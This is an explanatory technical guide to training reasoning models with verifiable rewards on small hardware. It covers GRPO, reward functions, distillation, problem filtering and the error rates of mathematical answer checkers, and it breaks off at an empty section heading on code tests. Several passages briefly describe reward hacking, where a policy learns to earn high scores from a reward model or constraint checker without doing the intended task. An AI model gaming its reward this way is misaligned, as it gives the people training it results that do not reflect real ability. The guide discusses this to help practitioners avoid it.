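# Designing reward functions and training reasoning models with verifiable rewards on limited hardware

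## What verifiable rewards are and how the training loop works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training code adjusts the model so that answers like the right ones become more likely. The method works well for mathematics problems with a known numerical answer and programming tasks that come with tests. Developers use it mostly to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

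A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Sampling one token after another yields a complete answer, and multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of that whole answer. So the model amounts to a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning has its own word for this, "policy", and as Raschka (2025), in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, explains, the word means nothing more than the model one wants to train. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on cheaper fine-tuning, defines the aim of RLVR as the highest possible expected reward. Written as a sum over answers, the quantity to maximize is

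$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x_i)\; r(x_i, y).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training problems, the inner sum runs over every possible answer $y$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the policy answers $x_i$ with $y$, and $r$ is the reward for that answer. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximize this average reward. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the policy can reach it by any chain of steps.

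RLVR can start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. A base model has been pretrained on a large body of text and continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model has had further training that teaches it to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook also called the RLHF Book, gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies Bush's name and then continues with scraps of web text, while a model with further training answers in two plain sentences and stops. The first step of this further training is normally supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. When those answers come from a stronger model, SFT is a form of distillation. In RLVR, unlike in SFT, the policy writes its own answers, and the training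 code needs only a way to check them.

### One problem through the loop

For the problem "What is 17 × 24? Put the final answer in a box," the training code samples four complete answers from the policy. Each answer is a rollout, and the four form a group. A program called the verifier then looks for a boxed number in each rollout and compares it with the correct answer, 408.

| Rollout | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
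|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68, boxed 408 | correct | 1 | +0.75 |
| 340 + 58, boxed 398 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| no working, boxed 418 | wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| 340 + 68, "the answer is 408", no box | no answer found | 0 | −0.25 |

The strictness in the last row is common practice. *Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning*, Manning's summary of a chapter from a textbook by Raschka, describes a verifier that grants a reward only if the answer is both correct and in the required format.

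The last column holds the advantage, which is a rollout's reward minus its group's average reward, which is 0.25 here. In its original form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm most of the guides use, also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. The training code then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make every token of the first rollout more probable and the tokens of the other three less probable. Many versions add a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy departs from a frozen copy of the starting model. The code then samples new rollouts from the updated policy on new problems and repeats the process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the largest run with a full public description. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the first model took 10,400 steps.

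All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so the update makes the fourth rollout's correct arithmetic less likely along with its failure to box the answer. It would also reinforce a lucky guess as much as a careful derivation. The method relies on training over thousands of problems, so that steps that tend to lead to accepted answers should become more likely relative to steps that don't.

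Suppose now that training has gone well and all four rollouts box 408. Every reward is 1, the average is 1, and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all four are wrong. **The policy learns from a group only when its rollouts score differently.** *RL from Verifiable Rewards*, a set of university lecture notes, makes the point about groups with equal rewards: they cost as much to generate as any others and supply no useful gradient. With a right-or-wrong reward one can work out how often this happens. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ (its pass rate), a group of $G$ independent rollouts contains both outcomes with probability

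$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If the policy solves a problem one time in fifty, a group of four samples contains both correct and incorrect answers about 8% of the time, and a group of sixteen about 28%. A problem the policy never solves provides no training signal at any group size.

Under GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, bad answers steer the model only when they share a group with a good one. If every answer in a group scores zero, the group has no effect, apart from any KL penalty. Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Guide*, a popular account from the makers of a fine-tuning library, doesn't make this clear. It describes a model that answers "What is 2+2?" with a long string of nonsense before it reaches 4, and argues that the bad answers are already steering the model away from nonsense. Longer training helps if the right answer turns up often enough to land in some groups, which may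 not happen on a small GPU budget.

### Verifiers, reward functions and reward models

A reward function can give different scores to different wrong answers. The verifier checks whether an answer is correct, and the reward function converts that result, along with any other criteria the designer chooses, into a number. Unsloth gives an example for the problem "2 + 2". One rule gives +1 if the output contains a number and −1 if it doesn't, and another gives +3 if the output matches the correct answer and −3 if it doesn't. The output "4" then scores 4, "5" scores −2 and "C" scores −4. If a group contains only "5" and "C", the rewards are unequal, so the policy becomes more likely to answer "5". That may be a useful first step for a model that answers with letters, but it also reinforces a wrong answer.

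Many authors use the two terms loosely because one function often does both jobs. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented models, one function checks the answer and returns 10 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. *DeepSeek-R1* used 1 and 0 for mathematics, and added a second reward of equal weight for placing the reasoning between designated tags.

A reward model, by contrast, is a separate neural network trained to predict human judgements. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method behind ChatGPT, which the RLHF Book breaks into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two or more answers is better, and train the reward model on them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the score that the reward model gives to the policy's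 answers. This works for qualities that nobody can write a test for, such as tone or helpfulness. However, the score is only a prediction of human approval, and with enough optimization the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. DeepSeek gave reward hacking as its main reason for keeping neural reward models out of its reasoning training, and the resources needed to retrain them as another.

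*Tulu 3* compares training with the verifier's reward alone to training with a reward model's score added, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The verifier alone did better on the GSM8K test questions, and adding the score made the results noisier, most visibly in the average over other benchmarks. The comparison covered only one task and one family of models, but it included six strengths of the KL penalty, so the result does not depend on a single setting.

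A verifier checks only what its author wrote into it, so the lecture notes' claim that it provides an objective signal that cannot be gamed is too strong. *Tulu 3* itself documents overoptimization on instructions with checkable constraints. Verifiers also suit only some tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine. For helpfulness and safety, DeepSeek went back to reward models, training the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and the safety model on 106,000 labelled responses.

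### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates the term "verifiable rewards". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did it with ordinary fine-tuning in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to write out reasoning and an answer for each problem in a training set. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the procedure with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that others had fine-tuned to answer directly.

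Zelikman and colleagues also showed that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, so wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient. Because failed problems supplied no training signal, the model stopped improving once it stopped solving new problems. To address this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, let it reason towards that answer, and then deleted the hint from the training example. GRPO uses failures differently, by lowering the probability of wrong answers when another rollout for the same problem is correct, but it has no built-in way to learn from a problem on which every rollout fails.

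*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. The usual algorithm for RLHF at the time was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, called a critic or value model, that is typically about as large as the policy. The critic estimates from a partial answer how much reward is still to come, and PPO uses this estimate as the baseline for judging the answer. The estimate is hard to learn when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic, sampled 64 answers to each question and used their average reward as the baseline. The rewards still came from a learned reward model.

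*Tulu 3* did the reverse later the same year, removing the reward model and keeping the critic. It coined the name RLVR and used a verification function in place of the reward model, training with PPO on about 30,000 prompts drawn from mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The team found that the critic worked best when it started as a copy of a reward model.

OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, had drawn the field's attention to long written reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish the training recipe. DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based rewards, so the reasoning training used neither a critic nor a reward model. The paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model without SFT, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers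 also grew longer and included more checking and backtracking, although DeepSeek had given it no demonstrations meant to teach these behaviors. DeepSeek notes that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematical and reasoning text in pretraining, so R1-Zero did not learn to reason from nothing. For the final R1, DeepSeek added stages of SFT and preference training to make the output readable, then distilled the model into smaller Qwen and Llama models.

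RLVR with GRPO takes less memory than RLHF with PPO, which matters for someone with one or two GPUs. RLHF with PPO uses four networks: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference model for the KL penalty. It trains both the policy and the critic, and training a network takes far more memory than running it. RLVR with GRPO uses only the policy and the reference model, and trains only the policy. Raschka's chapter leaves out the KL term in its implementation, so it needs only the policy. RLVR also takes less preparation. Training the final reward model for the 8-billion-parameter version of *Tulu 3* took nine hours on eight H100 GPUs, on top of the work of assembling preference data, whereas a mathematics verifier needs an answer key and some code.

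GRPO seems to lose little quality compared with PPO. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning. This is a single comparison by the company that invented GRPO, and it is better evidence that GRPO needs fewer resources and is easier to tune than that it is more accurate. GRPO still has to generate a whole group of answers for every update. Reasoning answers are long, so on small hardware the sampling often takes up most of the time.

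### Textbooks and guides

Several resources teach this loop, and they differ mainly in how much the reader builds. The RLHF Book is the broadest, covering SFT, reward models and preference training as well as RLVR. Lambert also maintains reference code for it, which implements PPO, GRPO and related algorithms. Part of that code began as *Policy Gradients*, a deliberately simple implementation that readers can step through in a debugger and use to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one 24 GB GPU.

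Raschka's textbook, which he announced in *Build a Reasoning Model From Scratch Is Out*, starts from a small Qwen3 base model, and the reader writes everything else. In the reinforcement learning chapter, the reader writes the sampling, rewards, advantages, loss and training loop, using 12,000 problems from MATH for training and 500 others for testing.

Using a library takes less code. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, provides the algorithm as a class called GRPOTrainer, and the user supplies a model, a dataset and a reward function. nilenso's *Reinforcement Learning with GRPO* (2026) shows about the smallest useful case, in which a small model learns to write Python from one pass-or-fail reward. Unsloth offers ready-made notebooks in which the user mostly edits reward functions. Its selling point is low memory use, though the memory figures in its guide are the vendor's own.

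Stanford's course CS336 has students implement SFT and GRPO themselves for a small mathematics model. *Training Math Reasoning Models with GRPO on Lambda Cloud with 2xH100s* (2026) describes such a run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with one GPU training the policy and the other generating rollouts. With Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, users train a small model from raw text, fine-tune it for conversation, and can then add a round of reinforcement learning on GSM8K.

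## Choosing a starting model and problems it sometimes solves

RLVR can make an answer more likely only if the model already produces it sometimes, so the training problems should be ones the starting model sometimes solves. With a small model, the first decision is whether to use reinforcement learning at all, because training the model to imitate a stronger one often takes less compute and gives better scores.

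### Distillation or reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It used reinforcement learning on one, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and only SFT on the other, with 800,000 examples generated with R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
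| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The comparison leaves out the resources used to train R1, but someone who downloads R1's answers doesn't have to train it. Distillation does need a teacher that can already do the task. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing models would still take stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs.

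The case for distillation looks even stronger below 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning experiments, with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, brought no meaningful gains on AIME. As the answers grew longer, the models started to repeat themselves. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, was more successful. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. But DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model scored 28.9% with about a fifth of the parameters.

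RLVR can also follow distillation. DeepSeek applied only SFT to its distilled models and expected that reinforcement learning would improve them further. Qu, Wang and colleagues trained the distilled 1.5B model with GRPO on competition problems in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), and its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.7 to 54.9. So it makes sense to distill first and add RLVR afterwards if a good teacher exists, and to use RLVR on its own if no available model does the task well enough to copy.

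### Letting a teacher mark every token

In ordinary distillation the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. When the student later makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a position it never saw in training, and the errors compound. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers and the teacher mark them token by token. For token $y_t$ in the student's answer to problem $x$, the training code computes

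$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This value is positive where the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative where it assigns a lower one. It replaces the advantage in the reinforcement learning update. Each token gets its own value, whereas GRPO gives one value to the whole rollout. The method needs no verifier or answer key.

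Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates how a teacher model scores a student's tokens, using a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A 4B student treated the question as plain arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

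The same post quotes the compute figures that drew attention to the method, taken from the Qwen team's Qwen3 report. The team began with an 8B model that had already been trained by ordinary distillation.

| Further training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |

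Thinking Machines Lab, which offers its own training service, then tried to reproduce the result. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation brought it to 70%. The lab estimates by extrapolation that SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as the distillation stage. The higher figure includes generating the teacher's answers. The saving applies only to the last ten points, though. Training up to 60% took more than twice as much computation as the distillation stage, even without counting the generation of the teacher's answers.

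In a more direct comparison, the lab also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning and then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, where reinforcement learning had taken 70, and the lab estimates the total saving in computation at 50 to 100 times. Reinforcement learning still had to find the behavior first, but anyone who can download a model trained this way can copy its behavior with a small fraction of the computation.

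According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the method works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student didn't encounter in its own training. A larger model from the same family can score higher on benchmarks and still teach the student nothing. If the student starts out too different from the teacher, it helps to first run SFT on the teacher's answers, as Thinking Machines Lab did in its main experiment.

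The teacher also requires extra memory, since it has to run alongside the student and supply token probabilities. Libraries are adding support for on-policy distillation, but not always at hobby scale. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a trial on a node with eight B200 GPUs, in which a 35B model learned a teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher, with a worked solution to the problem in its prompt. The student is given only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher only assigns probabilities to the student's tokens, and the solution makes these probabilities better informed. Each problem needs one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens, whereas the paper's GRPO baseline used eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens. The scores below are averages over three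 mathematics competitions.

| Starting model | Before | SFT | GRPO, best checkpoint | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

Self-distillation has a clear advantage over GRPO only for the smallest model. At 4B and 8B, it leads when each method is scored at its best checkpoint on the test problems, but its checkpoint at step 100 trails GRPO's best. The GRPO baseline was also handicapped because, within 100 steps, more than half of its batches had no spread in rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. Better-chosen problems would have reduced this handicap, though Zhao and colleagues present it as a weakness of outcome rewards. Self-distillation still uses fewer tokens, which makes it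 attractive to someone who has full written solutions and one GPU.

SFT lowered the average at all three sizes. The models already reasoned at length, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the concise style of the solutions, which shortened that reasoning.

### How much the starting model matters

According to the RLHF Book, the base model determines most of a final model's potential, and later training brings that potential out. The section on measurement discusses whether RLVR can add anything new. Two experiments show that the same training can succeed on one model and fail on another.

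*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B after identical training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both base models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per problem, Qwen solved about 60% and Llama about 30%.

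To find out why, they counted four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that has failed, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Before any training, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. They then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits, and ran the reinforcement learning again. This time Llama did as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones, but placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%. This points to the habits, rather than the extra length or the correctness of the examples, as the cause of the improvement.

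This is good evidence about cause, though it covers only one puzzle and two small models. A bigger model may not solve the problem, since Llama-3.1-70B also rarely backtracked. Reading a few dozen answers sampled from a candidate model takes little compute. If none of them recheck or revise earlier steps, a short round of SFT on answers that do can come before RLVR, even if some of those answers are wrong.

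In his University of Groningen bachelor's thesis, *No Supervision, No Problem*, Steringa worked closer to the scale of a home user. He trained each model on one 40 GB A100 GPU, using 240 GSM8K problems with six rollouts per problem. The scores are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

| Starting model | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 71.8% | 78.7% |
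| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 68.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.7% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.7% | 59.1% |

The three gains at the top are uncertain. The test set had only 60 problems, so they amount to two to five more problems solved. The models were also tested with only the question before training and with a structured prompt afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt.

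The 0.5B model's collapse is far too large for either explanation to account for. It learned the required format as well as the larger models did, but its answers shrank to about 30 tokens, a third as long as theirs, and left out the working. Steringa attributes this to limited capacity, but his reward function gave 0.4 out of 1 for format alone, and he used the same untuned settings for every model. The result is a good reason to start at 1.5B or above, but it doesn't establish that RLVR must fail at 0.5B.

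The distilled model in the last row is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Steringa compares it with the first row and concludes that pure reinforcement learning beats SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Pure reinforcement learning also took less time, 4.9 hours against 14.4. But he cut off every training rollout at 300 tokens, and DeepSeek had trained the distilled model to reason at length. With the structured prompt, that model scored 67.1% *before* GRPO, so when the prompt is kept the same, the training made it worse. Qu and colleagues got large gains from the same model by training on long rollouts. The thesis shows that a model trained to reason at length is a poor fit for a tight token limit. When memory is limited, a mathematics base model that answers briefly may well be the better starting point.

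### Measuring pass rates before training

After choosing a model, the next step is to find problems that it solves some of the time. Lambert describes a common filter that samples, for example, 16 answers to each candidate problem, scores them with the verifier, and keeps the problems that the model solves 20 to 80% of the time (4 to 12 correct answers out of 16).

The pass rate depends on the prompt, sampling temperature and length limit, so it should be measured with the settings planned for training. Steringa's distilled model, for example, scored 46.7% with the bare question and 67.1% with the structured prompt. Doubling the answer limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raised the bare-question score to 54.9%.

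Sixteen samples give a rough estimate of a problem's pass rate. A problem with a true pass rate of 30% will fall below the 20% cut about one time in four. This does little harm, since the purpose is to remove the extremes. The compute required matters more. Measuring all 7,473 training problems in GSM8K would take almost 120,000 rollouts, about forty times as many as one of Steringa's training runs. On small hardware it is better to test problems in random order and stop once enough have passed the filter.

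The filter removes both ends because a group whose rollouts all score alike produces no update. With a right-or-wrong reward and a pass rate of $p$, the chance of such a group is the chance that all $G$ rollouts are correct plus the chance that all are wrong:

$$P(\text{all scores alike}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
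| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | under 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 5% of the time. Within the 20 to 80% band, a group of eight has at most a 17% chance of being all correct or all wrong. A reward with partial credit can distinguish between wrong answers and so make some of the remaining groups useful, but it also adds more ways for the reward to go wrong.

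### Larger groups or more problems

Rollouts are the main use of compute, so a larger group usually means fewer problems per step. For example, a step might have 512 rollouts, the number DeepSeek used, on problems with a pass rate of 5%.

| Group size | Problems per step | Groups with both outcomes, on average | Rollouts in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 21.5 | 172 |
| 16 | 32 | 17.9 | 287 |
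| 64 | 8 | 7.7 | 493 |

Groups of 64 waste hardly any rollouts, but they are not much more efficient than groups of eight. The step contains about 26 correct answers whatever the group size, and at such a low pass rate almost every one has wrong answers beside it, even in a group of eight. Almost every correct answer therefore contributes to the update, and the wasted groups are nearly all groups of failures. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's average, the expected update for groups of size $G$ is $(1 - 1/G)$ times the true gradient of the average reward. That factor is 0.875 for groups of eight and 0.98 for groups of 64, so the eightfold increase in group size makes the expected update only about an eighth larger.

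Group size mostly changes the noise. A small group gives an unreliable average to compare against, while a large group makes the update depend on the few problems that happened to come up.

Choosing problems with pass rates closer to 50% helps more than sampling more rollouts per problem. The average squared advantage per rollout is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, about five times its value of 0.0475 at 5%. After filtering, 8 to 16 rollouts per problem is therefore a sensible default. More rollouts are worthwhile when the hard problems are the ones that matter and there are no easier versions to train on first.

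Goel and Li (2026) argue in *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples*, a post from the company Applied Compute, that rollouts are not equally informative and that rare successes teach the most. The advantages support this for hard problems. If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it has an advantage of 0.94, and each wrong answer has −0.06.

### Filtering while the policy improves

Pass rates go out of date during training. The policy may solve a problem half the time at the start and every time a few hundred steps later. Yu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with dynamic sampling. The training code generates groups for more problems than it needs, discards the groups whose scores are all the same, and updates the policy on the rest.

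Every update then uses a full batch of informative groups, but the code finds out which groups are useless only after paying to generate them. On average it has to generate

$$\frac{1}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

groups for each one it keeps. With groups of eight this is three at a pass rate of 5%, and barely more than one at 50%. Dynamic sampling is thus cheap on a well-filtered problem set and expensive on a poor one.

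Qu and colleagues measured the compute required on two of DeepSeek's distilled models. They also tested methods that predict which problems will be informative without first generating rollouts. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Problem selection | 1.5B score | 1.5B hours | 7B score | 7B hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 54.9 | 16 | 65.5 | 40 |
| dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 | 67.0 | 77 |
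| MoPPS (prediction from each problem's own record) | 55.4 | 17 | 65.9 | 42 |
| GPS (prediction from all problems' records) | 56.5 | 16 | 67.4 | 49 |

Dynamic sampling gained about one and a half points over random selection but nearly doubled the training time. On a single GPU, that gain isn't worth the extra time, and random selection might have closed part of the gap if it had run for as long.

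MoPPS keeps a running estimate of each problem's pass rate, based on past successes and failures. It is simple, but it has no information about problems that haven't come up yet, and its estimates for the others lag behind the policy. GPS, Qu and colleagues' own method, shares information between problems. A small separate model predicts the current pass rate of every problem in the pool from a numerical summary of the problem's text and the results of earlier steps. The code then picks problems with predictions near 50%, favoring ones that differ from each other and from the previous batch. It updates the predictor with the policy's actual results on those problems.

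GPS matched dynamic sampling with up to 69% fewer rollouts. In mathematics, it beat random selection by less than two points, which could be partly luck because the table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated training runs. Its lead on Countdown was more convincing, at 4.1 to 5.7 points.

Selecting problems that the policy solves about half the time also produces a curriculum, because harder problems replace easier ones as the policy improves. Developers can also set the order themselves. Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model, combined difficulty scheduling with filtering during training, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*. The verifier already marks every rollout, so for a small run it may be enough to log the results for each problem and stop drawing those that the policy has solved in all its recent attempts.

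### Training on a single problem

A run may need surprisingly few problems. Wang et al. (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, report positive results from RLVR on a single problem in some settings. The formula for uniform groups shows how one problem can keep supplying a signal. The signal becomes less frequent as the policy masters the problem, but even at a pass rate of 99%, about one in thirteen groups of eight responses still contains a failure.

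Thinking Machines Lab cites the result as an exception to its view that repeated reinforcement learning on the same prompt often makes a model, especially a large one, memorize the final answer. On-policy distillation carries less of this risk because the teacher scores every step of the reasoning. To test this, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on one problem about the limit of an expression with cube roots. After 20 steps with 256 rollouts each, the model came close to its teacher's score on AIME 2024. The lab picked the problem at random, so the result didn't depend on searching for an unusually good example, but it still comes from only one problem.

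## Writing the verifier: how answers are extracted and checked

A measured pass rate is only as accurate as the program that marks the answers. A verifier for mathematics must find the final answer in a rollout that may run to thousands of tokens, then check whether it is equivalent to the answer key. Its most common mistake is rejecting a correct answer written in a form that the verifier's author didn't expect.

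### Checking a mathematical answer

The prompt specifies where the model should put its final answer, usually inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a frame around an expression. The verifier looks for the last box in the rollout, because a model that rechecks its work may box one value and later correct it. If the model reasons between tags, the search should start after the closing tag. Otherwise a rollout that hits the token limit could earn a reward for an intermediate result. The code also has to count braces, because a search that stops at the first closing brace extracts only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`.

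The verifier then compares the extracted text with the answer key. Suppose a question asks for a length in meters and the key gives 1/2. The four answers below are all correct.

| Check | `1/2` | `\frac{1}{2}` | `0.5` | `0.5 meters` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical text | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| identical text after normalization | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| equal value | pass | pass | pass | fail |
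| equal value after removing the expected unit | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Normalization is a series of text replacements that strip spaces, dollar signs and a final period, and rewrite `\frac{1}{2}` as 1/2. Matching 1/2 with 0.5 requires comparing values, so the verifier turns both answers into expressions with an algebra library such as SymPy, subtracts one from the other, and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$ and $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$ as a pair that text comparison gets wrong, and the algebra step can match these too. Most answers match at the text stage, so the slower algebra only has to run on the rest.

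Each "fail" in the table is a false negative, a correct answer that the verifier rejects. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Making a check more lenient tends to reduce false negatives but increase false positives. For example, if the code deletes any words after the number, "0.5 kilometers" passes even when the question asks for a different unit, so the code should remove only the unit that the question asks for.

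### What existing checkers get wrong

Few people need to write the comparison from scratch. Hugging Face's Math-Verify, a library that parses LaTeX and compares expressions, is a common choice, and several training projects publish their own checkers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four options on 4,990 answers, using 43 kinds of rewriting. Some rewrites, such as adding a period, cannot change an answer's meaning, so any rejection of a rewritten correct answer is a false negative and nobody has to judge it by hand. Others deliberately changed the meaning to look for false positives.

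| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| string normalizer descended from DeepSeekMath's | 95.2% | whitespace and punctuation |
| text, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | unreduced fractions that it could not parse |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | whitespace and punctuation |

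These percentages don't rank the checkers for use in training, because real models don't produce the rewrites equally often and Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, which favors simple checkers. Whitespace and punctuation account for 93% of the failures under Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. The cause is mainly a trailing period or line break, and one line of code can strip both before the comparison.

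Xin also found a false positive that depends on the size of the answer. The checker in the second row treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000, but accepted every one it could parse when the key was 10,000 or more. A tolerance makes sense when the key is a rounded decimal, but whole numbers and fractions should match exactly.

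The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which covers reasoning models trained from DeepSeek's distilled models, compares five checkers on real rollouts. The Skywork team read samples by hand and dropped two checkers early. One lost parts of answers, such as an exponent, while parsing them, and the other sometimes stalled. The team adopted Math-Verify because the remaining two accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones. Its reward code first compares the parsed answer with the answer key as text and calls Math-Verify's comparison only if they differ. The team found it crucial to wrap the key in `\boxed{}` before that call, because parsing a bare key could alter the expression. Math-Verify still made mistakes on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

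The best measurements of checkers' error rates on real model output come from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They sampled answers to problems from four mathematics training sets, labeled them with GPT-4o, and checked those labels against human judgements on 1,000 examples. They ran three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on the answers from a 32B distilled model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged only 86% and was as low as 78% on the hardest dataset. Recall also fell as the model writing the answers got stronger. On a general science dataset, Math-Verify's recall was 47%.

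The higher figure of 38% that often appears as a false-negative rate is actually the share of *rejected* answers that were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that the TinyV project re-examined 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker and found 38.5% of them correct. This share depends heavily on how often the model is right. If a checker wrongly rejects 14% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, correct answers make up 12% of its rejections when the model is right half the time, and 56% when it is right 90% of the time.

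### Running code against tests

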